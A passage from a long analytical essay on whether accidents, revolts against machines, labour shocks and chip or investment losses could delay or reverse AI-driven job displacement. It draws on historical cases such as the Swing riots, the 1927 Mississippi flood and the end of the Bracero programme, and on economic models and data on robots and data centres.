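It is harder to show that the breaches caused all this. Anthropic made its conditional pledge before the breach, and the employees may also have started gathering signatures before OpenAI's disclosure, since collecting more than a thousand takes time. The first reason Amodei gave in September was how fast AI had advanced since about the summer, and in November he denied that an incident had caused Anthropic's delay. Public opposition to data centres was putting pressure on politicians at the same time. The breaches probably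 made it easier for people who already wanted a slowdown to ask for one, much as Chernobyl made lobbying against nuclear power more effective.

Companies can also go back on these commitments. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting outside evaluators in, but says the evaluators haven't received the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that mandatory tests and audits would have much effect unless failing them had real consequences.

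A worse accident might lead to tougher rules. In November 2026 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, warned of an AI Chernobyl. Ukraine, where the original Chernobyl accident happened, banned new reactors afterwards but gave up the ban because it needed the electricity. Governments would face a similar choice about AI if hospitals, banks and tax offices depended on it by then. They might ban only the training of more powerful models, which nobody would rely on yet, and existing models would continue to displace people.

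### Judging the next AI incident

The first question about a new incident is whether it stops one company or the whole industry. After a fatal robotaxi crash, for example, total rides across all robotaxi companies are more informative than what happens to the company responsible. If the total falls for a few weeks and then passes its old level, the accident delayed the industry, even if that company has closed.

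The effect of a company's pause depends on which activity it stops. Stopping the training of new models delays future abilities, but work returns to people only if employers also stop using the models they have. The length of a training pause can be compared with the current doubling time, after allowing for any research that continues. If the trend would otherwise have continued with a doubling time of four months, a two-week pause would delay progress by about a ninth of a doubling, and a two-year pause by six doublings.

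A frightening incident is most likely to produce lasting restraint if governments respond by appointing inspectors with access to every serious competitor and creating an authority that can block a model. Without them, each company has to trust its rivals' claims that they are holding back. If both are in place after the next breach, a long halt in frontier development becomes more plausible.

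## Revolts against machines

After an accident, regulators, customers and companies usually decide whether to hold a machine back, whereas in a revolt the people losing their work try to stop it. England had two large revolts against machines in the early nineteenth century.

### The Luddites

In 1811, knitters around Nottingham began breaking the knitting frames of employers who cut wages or made shoddy goods. They claimed to follow a General Ludd, who probably never existed. The movement spread to Yorkshire, where men smashed machines for finishing woollen cloth, and to Lancashire, where others attacked power looms.

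Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent more than 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. In January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men. The revolt was largely over by then, though attacks recurred in the Midlands for several years.

The Luddites did not stop the spread of power looms. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 100,000 twenty years later. Mill owners still had a strong reason to buy them, since rivals who used them could undercut handweavers anywhere in the country.

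### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The next revolt was on farms. Threshing grain by hand, to separate it from the husks, provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to riot, and more than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties, including attacks on 514 threshing machines by the end of the year. Landowners and clergymen received threatening letters, signed "Captain Swing", demanding higher wages and an end to the machines.

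The machines may not have caused the riots, since the harvest had been poor and there had just been revolutions in France and Belgium. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) compared 9,674 parishes in England and Wales, using newspaper advertisements from 1800 to 1830 and official farming surveys to locate threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent of those without one.

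This comparison could still mislead, for instance if farmers avoided buying machines where they expected unrest. The two economists therefore also compared parishes with different soils. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on light soils. Parishes with only heavy clay soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy clay, and less than half as many riots. Before 1830, soil made no clear difference to unrest. The machines therefore probably caused many of the riots.

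The number of riots each machine caused is less certain. The soil method gives about 6.4 riots per recorded machine, but the records missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and published advertisements mentioned the machines in only 36 of those parishes. If the records missed the same share everywhere, the true figure would be about 0.7 riots per machine (6.4 × 36/320).

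Caprettini and Voth also found that the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes nearer manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work. They call this result tentative. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land where labourers had kept a cow or a few sheep.

### How long the riots delayed the machines

The army put down the Swing riots. According to the author Naomi Clifford, the courts tried nearly 2,000 people and sentenced 252 to death, of whom 19 were hanged. Most of the others went to prison or to the penal colonies.

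The rioters may nevertheless have achieved more than the Luddites. The abstract of an earlier version of Caprettini and Voth's study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reports that adoption of new technology and patenting slowed "for decades" where people had rioted. The main text of the published article doesn't repeat this claim, so the claim is weaker evidence than the results on what caused the riots. But the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé also concluded in their 1969 book on the riots that threshing machines did not return on the old scale for many years.

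Farmers in the south of England could do without the machines fairly easily. Labour was cheap in winter, and farmers paid the local tax that supported the unemployed, so a machine that put men out of work saved its owner less than it seemed to. Caprettini and Voth mention an Oxfordshire farmer who, around 1850, had so many labourers that he had them dig his fields with spades instead of ploughing.

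If the slowdown lasted for decades, some labourers kept their winter threshing for much of their working lives, which comes close to a reversal in their parishes. Farmers elsewhere kept buying machines, and steam-powered threshing was normal across England by the late nineteenth century, so in the country as a whole the riots only delayed mechanisation.

### Jedlička's social singularity

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that forecasts of gradual disempowerment leave out conflict of this kind. He objects that the account by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contain only positive feedback, in which each harm makes the next more likely. Negative feedback would make further harm less likely. For example, layoffs might anger voters, who then elect a government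 that taxes robots. Jedlička considers both accounts technologically deterministic because the people in them are mostly passive.

Jedlička describes several ways people could change the course of AI. The first is through their beliefs, true or false. If customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, anger over layoffs depends on whether people blame AI for them, even if the real cause was a manager's bad decision.

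Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose wages or profits depend on the AI industry, facing "anti-AI radicals", who have lost jobs or control over their lives. He thinks the radicals could be better organised than earlier machine-breakers, because many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals.

Institutions also affect the outcome. They can lock in a technical standard, as the British Parliament did in 1846 when it set a standard width for railway tracks. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds in the European Union, China and the United States because their laws and welfare systems differ. A revolt that stopped AI in one of them might therefore not stop it from spreading in another.

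The last group of mechanisms is psychological. Jedlička cites an experiment in which young children grew attached to cuddly robots within days and turned to them for comfort while their mothers were away. Other people may feel that AI systems watch them or tell them what to do, and resist to get their freedom back.

Several of these mechanisms could speed up displacement. Workers who depend on the AI industry would defend it, and children comforted by robots might grow up to accept robot nurses. Jedlička gives good reasons to think more than one future is possible, but does not estimate how likely each one is.

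His main proposal is the social singularity. The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances so far that it transforms society. A social singularity would come earlier, if people expected that point so strongly that their reaction redirected how companies develop AI, employers use it or governments control it. Ordinary protests and regulatory delays don't qualify. People who believed a prediction of superhuman AI could then make it false by stopping the AI's development.

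Such a reaction would not require a war or plague, and it could come while governments and employers still depend on people. Similarly, in Butler's novel *Erewhon*, a book is enough to turn people against machines.

Jedlička concedes that nobody can predict when an upheaval will come, since revolutions often surprise even the people who take part in them. He also accepts that displacement could continue for a long time before an upheaval interrupted it. A failed revolt might strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades.

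Caprettini and Voth cite research that links the Swing riots to the political reforms of the 1830s. But the Reform Act of 1832 did not give farm labourers the vote, and the Poor Law of 1834 made it harder for them to get help when they were out of work.

### Soldiers who can refuse

Kulveit and colleagues say little about revolt. As Jedlička reads them, they assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain any revolt. Both English revolts failed against human soldiers, so a government doesn't need AI to defeat scattered crowds.

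Replacing soldiers with AI would matter more in an uprising so large that soldiers sympathised with it. In Petrograd in 1917, much of the garrison mutinied rather than go on shooting at demonstrators, and the tsar abdicated within days. A revolt therefore has a better chance before a government automates its security forces.

### Why people displaced early find few allies

A revolt also needs enough people to join it. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) uses a mathematical model to explain why people who have already lost work to AI get little help from those who may lose it later.

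In the model, one movement wants to restrict AI to uses that assist people, and the other wants to let it replace them. Call them the resisters and the replacers. The resisters consist of m equal groups and the replacers of n equal groups. In total, the replacers have s times as much strength, which includes money, supporters and morale. One group from each side fights at a time, for instance in a lawsuit or over a contract. The resisters' chance of winning each battle is

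p = 1 / (1 + sm/n).

The resisters win the whole conflict once they have won n more battles than they have lost. They lose it once they have lost m more than they have won. Writing x for sm/n, their overall chance of victory is

q = (1 − x^m) / (1 − x^(m+n)),

or m/(m + n) if x equals 1.

A movement that splits into smaller groups loses more of its battles but can survive more defeats. The table shows the result when the replacers are twice as strong (s = 2) and have four groups (n = 4).

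| Number of resisting groups | Chance of winning a battle | Chance of winning overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 percent | 52 percent |
| 2 | 50 percent | 33 percent |
| 4 | 33 percent | 6 percent |

Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best against a sufficiently strong opponent, though it may not be against a weak one. If the replacers were only half as strong as the resisters, resisters split into four separate groups would win 94 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for a united movement.

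The model then lets each group decide whether to unite. Joining an alliance costs c at once, for example in strike pay for people in another trade, while victory brings a benefit b every year. People value a benefit less the longer they have to wait for it, at a rate r. If uniting raises the chance of victory from q₀ to q₁, a group gains by joining only if

(q₁ − q₀) × b / (e^r − 1) > c.

In the example, uniting four groups raises the chance of victory by about 46 percentage points. Suppose joining requires a sacrifice equal to five years' benefit. The gain is worth about nine years' benefit to patient people with r = 0.05, who join, but only about two years' benefit to people with r = 0.2, who refuse. The alliance forms only if everyone agrees, so one refusal prevents it.

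People may also refuse to resist because they underestimate the threat or think resistance is hopeless. Park and Tegmark give the example of digital artists, many of whom thought in 2022 that the danger from AI image generators was exaggerated. A year later, the generators had improved so much that many artists were losing income. Office work may be at a similar stage, since the employment gap among young workers has not reached their experienced colleagues, who would be their most useful allies.

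The model assumes that a successful revolt is permanent, although employers could return to automation a few years later. It also keeps each side's strength fixed, although displacement would change it. Park and Tegmark call their historical evidence preliminary.

### Opposition to data centres

A planned data centre affects all its neighbours at once, whatever their jobs, so its opponents find allies more easily. In February 2026 the city council of New Brunswick, New Jersey, voted unanimously to stop a data centre less than two weeks after the plan became public (Jefferson Public Radio, *Inside the Box*, 2026). More than 300 people had come to a room built for 80.

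According to Data Center Watch figures cited by Jefferson Public Radio, opponents blocked or delayed 75 data centre projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, and the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833. More than 300 towns, cities and counties have imposed bans or temporary stops. In July, New York's governor paused state permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more. Texas also paused approvals of grid connections for data centres during 2026.

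Opposition has continued to grow since then. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reported that some governments were adopting restrictions before anyone had proposed a project. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that $64 billion of planned investment was halted in the third quarter. This figure can't be compared directly with the $130 billion for the first quarter, which includes projects that opponents only delayed.

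Politicians have reason to heed opposition to data centres. Support for them among Virginia's voters fell from 69 percent in 2023 to 35 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local political revolts threaten to derail US data center projects*, and a Missouri town voted out half its council over the issue. Even so, Aton (2026) found in *Coming to a county near you* that governors and state legislators were hesitant to follow New York.

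These campaigns have changed what companies build and where, but they have done little to slow displacement so far. *The Rising Challenge of Moratoriums on Data Center Construction and Industry Adaptation*, an article in the electrical contractors' trade magazine EC&M, names shortages of power and workers as the main obstacles to construction and describes demand as strong. A company that can't build in New Jersey can try another state, and New York's pause is due to end in July 2027.

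If opposition left the stock of AI chips a fifth smaller than it would otherwise have been, and the stock then kept doubling every 9 months, the industry would be about three months behind (9 × log2(1/0.8) ≈ 2.9). The delay would be longer if opposition spread enough to slow growth every year.

EC&M reports that opponents of data centres object mainly to higher electricity bills, environmental damage and the use of land, so most are not trying to save jobs from AI. A company could meet many of these objections by paying for its own power lines, and a bill that passed a House committee by 52 votes to 0 would require large data centres to do this. If companies did so, the campaign would have redirected construction without reducing it. Construction unions generally support the projects because they provide years of work, so builders are among the first people to lose jobs when a town blocks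 a data centre.

### Union contracts and reserved occupations

Unions have more directly affected who does the work, though in few occupations. Hollywood's writers struck for almost five months in 2023 and won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024, and their contract, which runs until 2030, keeps a ban on fully automated machinery.

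The dockworkers had unusual bargaining power because importers could not easily send their ships elsewhere. The ban on full automation also binds employers at all the ports the contract covers, so they can't undercut one another by automating fully. But the ban has to be renewed in each new round of bargaining, and the contract runs only until 2030, well short of a generation.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wants societies to set aside some work for people. In an essay of August 2026, which The National (2026) quotes, he calls this domain "Human Reserved". He compares it to a nature reserve, which a society could develop but chooses not to, according to Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026). Some jobs would stay human permanently, and his examples of work that suits people include childcare and jury service. Others would be protected temporarily, such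 as the jobs of factory workers too close to retirement to start a new career. Workers in a protected profession could still use AI to do their jobs better.

Gates also proposes taxing robots and AI tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies usually measure and bill use. He argues that the current tax system encourages employers to replace people with machines. Such a tax would reduce the incentive to automate across many occupations, whereas reserving an occupation for people prohibits automation only in that occupation.

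Gates can imagine reserving at most 40 percent of jobs at first, and he calls that an extreme version. Axios raises the problems of who would choose the jobs, how to stop companies from cheating, and what to do when foreign competitors automate the same work. Foreign competition is less of a problem for local services, such as childcare or the work of New Jersey's petrol attendants. Gates's plan is still a proposal and has not affected employment.

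### Judging a new revolt

The damage rioters do is a poor guide to how long a revolt will delay automation. The Luddites broke many machines, but mill owners had strong reasons to replace what they broke. The Swing rioters probably had a longer effect because southern farmers could manage without threshing machines. To predict a new revolt's effect, it helps to know how much employers would lose by keeping human workers and whether competitors outside the area would still be free to automate.

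A revolt is more dangerous to a government if people whose jobs are still safe join in, and if soldiers or police start refusing orders. If neither happens, the government can probably suppress it. Even after a successful revolt, people will keep the work only if a law or contract binds competing employers.

What protesters demand also affects whether a revolt reverses displacement. Stopping a data centre limits the supply of computing power, but it doesn't oblige any employer to hire people. A better measure of reversal is whether, several years later, firms in the affected area still use fewer machines and employ more people than similar firms elsewhere.

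## Plagues, wars and recessions that remove workers

A plague or war that removes workers gives employers a stronger reason to buy machines, unlike a revolt, which makes machines riskier to own. The shortage of workers can speed up displacement even while it raises wages for those who remain. A recession removes jobs instead, and people become cheaper to hire because more of them are looking for work.

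### When a machine pays for itself

Suppose the warehouse owner can buy a packing robot that costs 50,000 a year and does the work of two packers. The robot saves her money only if each packer costs more than 25,000 a year. If packers cost 22,000 each, two cost 44,000 and she has no reason to switch. If an epidemic then kills many of the town's workers and the survivors can demand 27,000, two packers cost 54,000 and the robot saves her 4,000 a year.

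The robot's yearly cost might consist of 20,000 for upkeep, 20,000 for wear (a price of 200,000 spread over ten years) and 10,000 for interest at 5 percent. The table shows how the wage at which the robot becomes worth buying changes with circumstances.

| Situation | Yearly cost of the robot | Packers it replaces | It pays once each packer costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 50,000 | 2 | 25,000 |
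| Interest rate rises to 10 percent | 60,000 | 2 | 30,000 |
| Too few orders to keep two packers busy | 50,000 | 1 | 50,000 |
| She already owns the robot and can't resell it | 20,000 | 2 | 10,000 |

The last row shows why a temporary shortage of workers can have a lasting effect. If wages fall back to 22,000 after she has bought the robot, getting rid of it would save her only the upkeep, so she would return to human packers only if they cost less than 10,000 each. By the time the robot wears out, a new one may be cheaper or better.

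Taxes also affect the choice between workers and machines. In *The Post-COVID World, Inequality and Automation*, Acemoglu (2021) put the effective tax rate on American labour at more than 25 percent over the previous 40 years. The rate on equipment and software had fallen from about 15 percent to less than 5 percent in many cases. Some employers may therefore be close to automating before any shock arrives.

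Economists disagree about whether scarce labour also leads to better machines. Acemoglu's *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2009) contrasts standard growth models, in which a larger workforce encourages technological progress, with the historian John Habakkuk's claim that American technology advanced faster than Britain's in the nineteenth century because American labour was scarce. Acemoglu argues that the effect depends on what the technology does. When packers are scarce, a robot that replaces them becomes more valuable, but a scanner that every packer carries becomes less valuable because fewer are needed.

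### The Mississippi flood of 1927

In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees and flooded about 67,000 square kilometres. The cotton planters there depended on poorly paid Black labourers and sharecroppers, who farmed a plot in return for part of the crop. Tractors could already do much of the work before the harvest, but few planters used them because they still needed people to pick the cotton and so kept workers all year.

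Refugee camps took in 45 percent of the Black population of the flooded areas in Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas. Local planters effectively controlled the camps, and guards forced people to work on the levees and beat those they caught leaving. Many families left the region's plantations permanently, and some moved to Chicago. In November 1927 an engineering magazine reported that in parts of the Delta, where no crop could be grown that year, at least two-thirds of families had left and farm-machinery salesmen were busy.

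Hornbeck and Naidu (2014), in *When the Levee Breaks*, followed 163 counties in four states from 1900 to 1970. They compared flooded counties with others in the same state that had been similar before the 1927 flood. By 1930 the Black share of the population had fallen by about 14 percent in a fully flooded county relative to one that stayed dry. The value of farm machinery was no higher in the flooded county in 1930, but by 1940, after adjustments for geography, it was about 46 percent higher, and by 1970 it was more than double that of the dry county.

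The first changes were small in absolute terms. Hornbeck and Naidu estimate that flooding added about 4 tractors per 100 farms by 1940 and 62 per 100 by 1970. Farmers in flooded counties also kept more mules and horses than their neighbours in 1940, and did not start giving them up faster until the 1950s, when mechanical cotton pickers were spreading.

The gap in machinery kept widening after the flood, which suggests that planters weren't just replacing equipment the flood had destroyed. If they had been, the gap should have been widest soon after the flood and then closed as farmers elsewhere replaced their own equipment. The two economists also found that counties near other large southern rivers, which hadn't flooded, lost no more of their Black population than counties further away and didn't mechanise faster.

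The estimates for the later decades are less secure, because so much else changed in the South after 1940. The flood also didn't reduce the total population much, since white workers moved in, but the planters had lost their cheapest workers, and that was enough to make machines more attractive. The planters hadn't wanted this outcome. They tried to force their workers to return, and when that failed, the value of their land didn't jump. Employers facing a labour shortage may therefore try coercion before they turn to machines.

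### The end of the Bracero programme

From 1942 until the end of 1964, the United States admitted Mexican men, known as braceros, for temporary farm work. It ended the programme partly to raise the wages of American farm workers. This excluded almost half a million workers without the deaths or damage of a plague or flood, so it is a better test of how employers respond to losing workers.

In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (2018), Clemens, Lewis and Postel compared states by how heavily their farms had relied on braceros. If farmers had kept the same methods and crops, wages should have risen most in the states that lost the most workers. The data ruled out this rise, which the policy's supporters had expected. The estimated effects on wages and employment were indistinguishable from zero, so a small effect remains possible.

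Clemens and colleagues explain this mainly by farmers adopting methods that needed less labour and changing which crops they grew. Tomatoes are the best-known example. In 1964 workers still picked nearly all of California's canning tomatoes by hand, but by 1968 machines harvested about 95 percent of them. Engineers and plant breeders at the University of California had already spent years developing a harvester and a tomato tough enough to be picked by it. Strawberry and lettuce growers couldn't buy a comparable machine.

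Anyone who looks only at wages may miss a labour shortage, because employers who can switch to machines quickly may do so before pay has risen much.

### Soldiers taken from English farms

Britain fought France almost continuously from 1793 to 1815. At the peak, its army and navy had more than 350,000 men, or 10 to 14 percent of the adult male workforce. *Fighting for Growth* (Voth, Caprettini and Trew, 2022) tested whether farmers bought more machines where recruiters took more men.

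Researchers divided England and Wales into about 2,600 equal cells and used military records to find out where soldiers and sailors came from. They found 4,875 machines, mainly through newspaper advertisements for farm sales. Of these, 3,878 replaced manual labour, as threshing machines did. The others, such as turnip cutters, did work that hardly anyone had done before.

The navy preferred to recruit in trading ports, where few people farmed, so a simple comparison could hide the effect. The three economists addressed this by using the depth of the water near the coast. Naval captains had to find their own crews and often sent boats ashore to seize men. Their large warships needed water about 15 metres deep to anchor, so among places near the coast, the navy took more men from those close to deep water.

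Two farming districts in Norfolk illustrate the method. The navy recruited in Smithdon, which was 2.4 kilometres from deep water, but not in Clackclose, which was 39 kilometres away. The advertisements mention 14 labour-saving machines in Smithdon and 7 in Clackclose.

Along the whole coast, raising naval recruitment by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much places differ) increased the number of labour-saving machines by 0.57 to 0.92 standard deviations. Recruitment had no clear effect on the number of other machines, as one would expect if farmers were responding to a shortage of workers. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a simple comparison across all of England and Wales gives only about 0.2 standard deviations. Voth and colleagues attribute the difference largely to patchy records of where sailors came from.

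Recruitment led to more threshing machines where there were trained mechanics, such as watchmakers and wheelwrights, and where a local bank could lend to farmers. The machines stayed after the men came home, partly because they had become more efficient and reliable. Counties with more threshing machines produced better designs at agricultural shows decades later. Labourers had to compete with machines that farmers had bought while the men were away, and in 1830 many labourers joined the Swing riots.

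### The Black Death

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of England's people in 1348 and 1349. Landowners competed for the surviving workers, and in 1351 Parliament passed a law to hold wages at their old level. The law slowed the rise in wages but didn't stop it. Food prices stayed high for a generation, so most of the gain in living standards came after about 1375. By the middle of the fifteenth century, a labourer's wages bought roughly twice as much as before the plague.

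The historian David Herlihy argued that scarce labour also encouraged people to invent machines, such as the printing press. A press did replace many scribes. But Johannes Gutenberg began printing about a century after the plague, and demand for books had grown in the meantime, so it is hard to say how much the shortage of workers contributed.

Other evidence suggests that the labour shortage after the Black Death did little to spur mechanization. Watermills, spinning wheels and mechanical clocks were all in use before the plague reached England in 1348. The number of mills in England fell afterwards because there were fewer people to eat the flour. Many landowners saved labour without new machines by turning grain fields into pasture, since one shepherd could look after land that had needed a team of ploughmen and reapers.

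No one has counted medieval machines as they have those on English farms around 1800, so the dispute may never be settled. But England's population stayed low for well over a century, and the high wages of that period produced no general mechanisation. Employers had few machines to choose from. In much of eastern Europe, where labour was also scarce, lords eventually tied peasants more tightly to the land. The Mississippi planters attempted something similar with less success.

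### Recessions and jobless recoveries

Employers in a recession can hire people easily, so the argument from scarce labour doesn't apply. Investment usually falls as well. American private investment dropped by more than 80 percent between 1929 and 1932. According to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, firms around the world installed about 113,000 industrial robots in 2008, 60,000 in 2009 and 120,000 in 2010. The slump therefore delayed the robot industry's growth by roughly two years.

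A recession can speed up displacement if employers use it to reorganise. A business owner who has already laid off her packers won't face their objections to a packing robot, and installing one disrupts little work when orders are few.

In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, first circulated in 2012, Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu studied routine occupations in the United States, such as factory and clerical jobs that follow set procedures. They found that nearly nine-tenths of the job losses in these occupations since the mid-1980s occurred during recessions or within a year of them. After the recessions of 1991, 2001 and 2009, output recovered while employment lagged, which economists call a jobless recovery. Jaimovich and Siu calculated that these recoveries would not have been jobless if routine occupations had bounced back as they did after earlier recessions.

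Critics doubt that technology caused the jobless recoveries in the United States. Christopher Foote and Richard Ryan pointed out in 2015 that many middle-skill jobs are in construction and manufacturing, which always shrink sharply in a recession. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied 71 recessions in 17 other countries from 1970 to 2011. Employment did not recover more slowly after the recent ones, even in industries that had many robots or routine tasks. Since firms in those countries had access to the same machines, something specific to the United States probably contributed to its jobless recoveries.

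Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn (2018) used online job advertisements to study how employers' requirements changed after the 2008 financial crisis. In the American cities where employment fell most, advertisements became more likely to require education, experience or computer skills. The difference lasted at least until the end of 2015. Firms that raised their requirements also tended to invest more, which suggests that they were replacing routine work with machines and hiring people with greater skills to work alongside the machines.

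Employers may also raise their requirements because they have plenty of applicants. Alicia Sasser Modestino, Daniel Shoag and Joshua Ballance found that employers relaxed some of their requirements as unemployment fell between 2010 and 2014. The supply of applicants doesn't explain the part of the increase that lasted, but it does mean that technology contributed less than the initial jump in requirements suggests.

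Farm mechanisation in the Depression of the 1930s depended heavily on who had money to invest. Fligstein's *The Transformation of Southern Agriculture and the Migration of Blacks and Whites* traces the migration from the South after 1930 to the crisis in cotton farming. The federal government paid subsidies to large owners, who planted less cotton, bought tractors and displaced their tenants. Labour was cheap, but the owners needed less of it and had public money to spend. Hornbeck and Naidu found that their results for the flooded counties held up after they accounted for differences in this federal spending.

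### What happened after Covid-19

The Covid-19 pandemic gave employers several possible reasons to automate, as workers fell ill or stayed at home, customers avoided contact with staff, and governments closed workplaces. After surveying large companies, the World Economic Forum forecast in 2020 that machines might displace 85 million jobs worldwide by 2025 and 97 million new ones might emerge. Tahsin Saadi Sedik and Jiae Yoo of the International Monetary Fund found in 2021 that firms had adopted robots faster after earlier epidemics, especially severe ones.

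Acemoglu also warned in 2021 that the pandemic had given employers more reason to replace people with machines, and he thought they were already doing so. He cited work by Alex Chernoff and Casey Warman, who had measured which occupations combined a high risk of infection with tasks that machines could do. Their results showed where employers might automate, but not whether they had.

Robot sales in the first year gave little support to the predictions. The International Federation of Robotics reported almost no growth in worldwide installations in 2020. Installations rose by 31 percent to about 517,000 in 2021, reached 553,000 in 2022, and levelled off at around 540,000 a year in 2023 and 2024. More than half of the robots went to China, so American labour shortages can explain only a small part of the increase.

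Robot orders in North America rose and fell more sharply. According to the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade group, firms ordered about 31,000 robots in 2020, 40,000 in 2021 and 44,000 in 2022. Employers were struggling to fill vacancies at the time, but they also had plenty of customers and could borrow cheaply. In 2023, after a steep rise in interest rates, orders fell by 30 percent, to about their 2020 level. Some firms had also ordered early because they feared delivery delays. If the pandemic did increase robot sales, most of the increase had disappeared within three years.

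Firms' spending on software rose in 2020 while spending on equipment fell. Much of this software helped people work from home and did not replace them. But companies also learned to run more of their business online, which may have made it easier to adopt AI systems later. That effect is hard to measure separately because better AI systems, such as ChatGPT, soon became available.

The recovery of American employment is the clearest evidence against a wave of displacement. Employers cut about 22 million jobs in March and April 2020, but employment had returned to its earlier level by the summer of 2022. In early 2023 unemployment fell to 3.4 percent, the lowest rate since 1969. Pay rose fastest for the lowest-paid workers, many of them in restaurants and shops. Governments had supported incomes during the closures, so customers had money to spend when businesses reopened. Some tasks disappeared,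 such as taking orders at a counter, but employers mostly hired people again.

### Whether the customers survive

The flood, the end of the Bracero programme and the Napoleonic Wars all removed workers without removing many customers, so employers had as much to produce as before and fewer people to produce it. Planters sold their cotton on a world market. American shoppers still bought canned tomatoes after the braceros had gone. English farm workers who became soldiers and sailors still needed food.

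A worldwide plague would kill customers as well as workers. If it killed half of a warehouse's packers and half of its customers, the owner might not need a robot to replace the lost packers. She might still buy one if the surviving packers could earn much more elsewhere, but after the Black Death, mills went out of use because there were fewer people to feed. The evidence from a single region therefore probably overstates how much a worldwide plague would speed up automation.

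The same epidemic can have opposite effects on mechanisation in different industries. Cholera killed about 100,000 people in France in 1832, a similar number in 1849 and more than 140,000 in 1854. In the years that followed, the worst-hit areas had slightly more mechanised ploughs per farm labourer but slightly fewer steam-powered machines per industrial worker. Steam engines needed people to run them, so losing workers made the engines less useful, at least for a time.

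Scarce labour is most likely to speed up displacement when a suitable machine is already on sale, demand for the product holds up, and employers have money or can borrow it. If demand or credit collapses, employers buy far fewer machines, as they did in 2009, even if the machines work well. A recession may delay purchases for a year or two, but when customers return, employers may buy better machines instead of rehiring everyone they laid off.

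### Judging a new epidemic, war or slump

After an epidemic or a mobilisation, comparing each industry's loss of workers with its loss of sales helps show where employers might install new machines. An industry that has lost a tenth of its workers but none of its orders is a likely candidate. Employers have less need of new machines if they can bring in migrants, hire people who weren't working before or move production abroad.

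The effect of a worker shortage also depends on what machines employers can buy or rent. AI systems can already do part of the work of programmers and customer-service staff, and a firm can rent more of these systems without building anything. A shortage of those workers would probably lead to displacement within months. A shortage of roofers or care workers would have a weaker effect as long as robots do their work badly. This difference will change as the machines improve, so Covid-19 may be a poor guide to the next pandemic.

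None of these shocks is likely to reverse the displacement of workers by machines. A shortage of workers raises pay for those who remain, but it also gives employers a reason to manage with fewer of them. A slump lowers wages and can sharply reduce purchases of machines, but it rarely leads employers to scrap the ones they own. It would only delay displacement unless it kept credit expensive or demand low for many years. A crash in AI investment might be an exception, because it would cut funding to the companies that build the machines as well as those that buy them.

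The best time to measure a shock's effect on displacement is after the workers or customers have returned. If employment and hours in the affected jobs regain their old share of the economy within a few years, as most American jobs did after Covid-19, the shock caused little lasting displacement. If output recovers but those jobs don't, researchers can check whether employers bought machines, moved the work abroad or closed the less productive sites.

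## Loss of chips, electricity or investment

Losing chips, electricity or investment would make machines scarce while the workers are still there, so it looks more likely to give people their work back than a plague or war that removes workers. Losing workers gives employers a reason to buy machines.

### What automation depends on

The American company Nvidia sells the most AI chips, and Google designs its own with another American firm, Broadcom. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures other firms' designs, makes most of these chips. It earns 70 percent of the world's revenue from contract chip manufacturing, according to Bloomberg Economics (2026). Only ASML, a Dutch company, produces the machines needed to print the finest circuits.

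AI chips run in data centres, which need a steady supply of electricity. By January 2026 the world's AI chips had as much computing power as 15 million H100s, an Nvidia chip launched in 2022. They needed more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle operate data centres with 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Mint's *The AI bond bonanza could be a big problem* (2026).

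All this is expensive. The five largest data-centre operators are spending about $772 billion in 2026, and markets expect more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Mint's *The AI boom now runs on debt* (2026). Most new chips add to the stock rather than replace worn-out ones. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so at least two-thirds of the computing power in use that December was less than a year old.

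### A war over Taiwan

Taiwan makes 62 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips, which do calculations rather than store data. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. Bloomberg Economics thinks that war is unlikely for now but that the risk is rising.

In its war scenario, the United States and China fight over Taiwan and stop trading with each other. Missiles, cyberattacks or a blockade close the island's chip factories, and China stops exporting the older types of chip used in cars and many robots. World output is 9.6 percent lower after a year, a loss of about $10.6 trillion. Output falls by 6.6 percent in the United States, 11 percent in China and 23 percent in South Korea. A blockade without a war would reduce world output by about 5 percent, according to a Bloomberg forecast cited in Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic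 damage* (2026).

These figures depend heavily on their assumptions. Bloomberg Economics assumes that factories using chips cut production in line with the chip supply. Stockpiles would reduce the loss, but if every industry that needs chips stopped completely, it would exceed 15 percent. The scenario lasts a year for simplicity, although a few months of fighting seems plausible. It also leaves out nuclear weapons.

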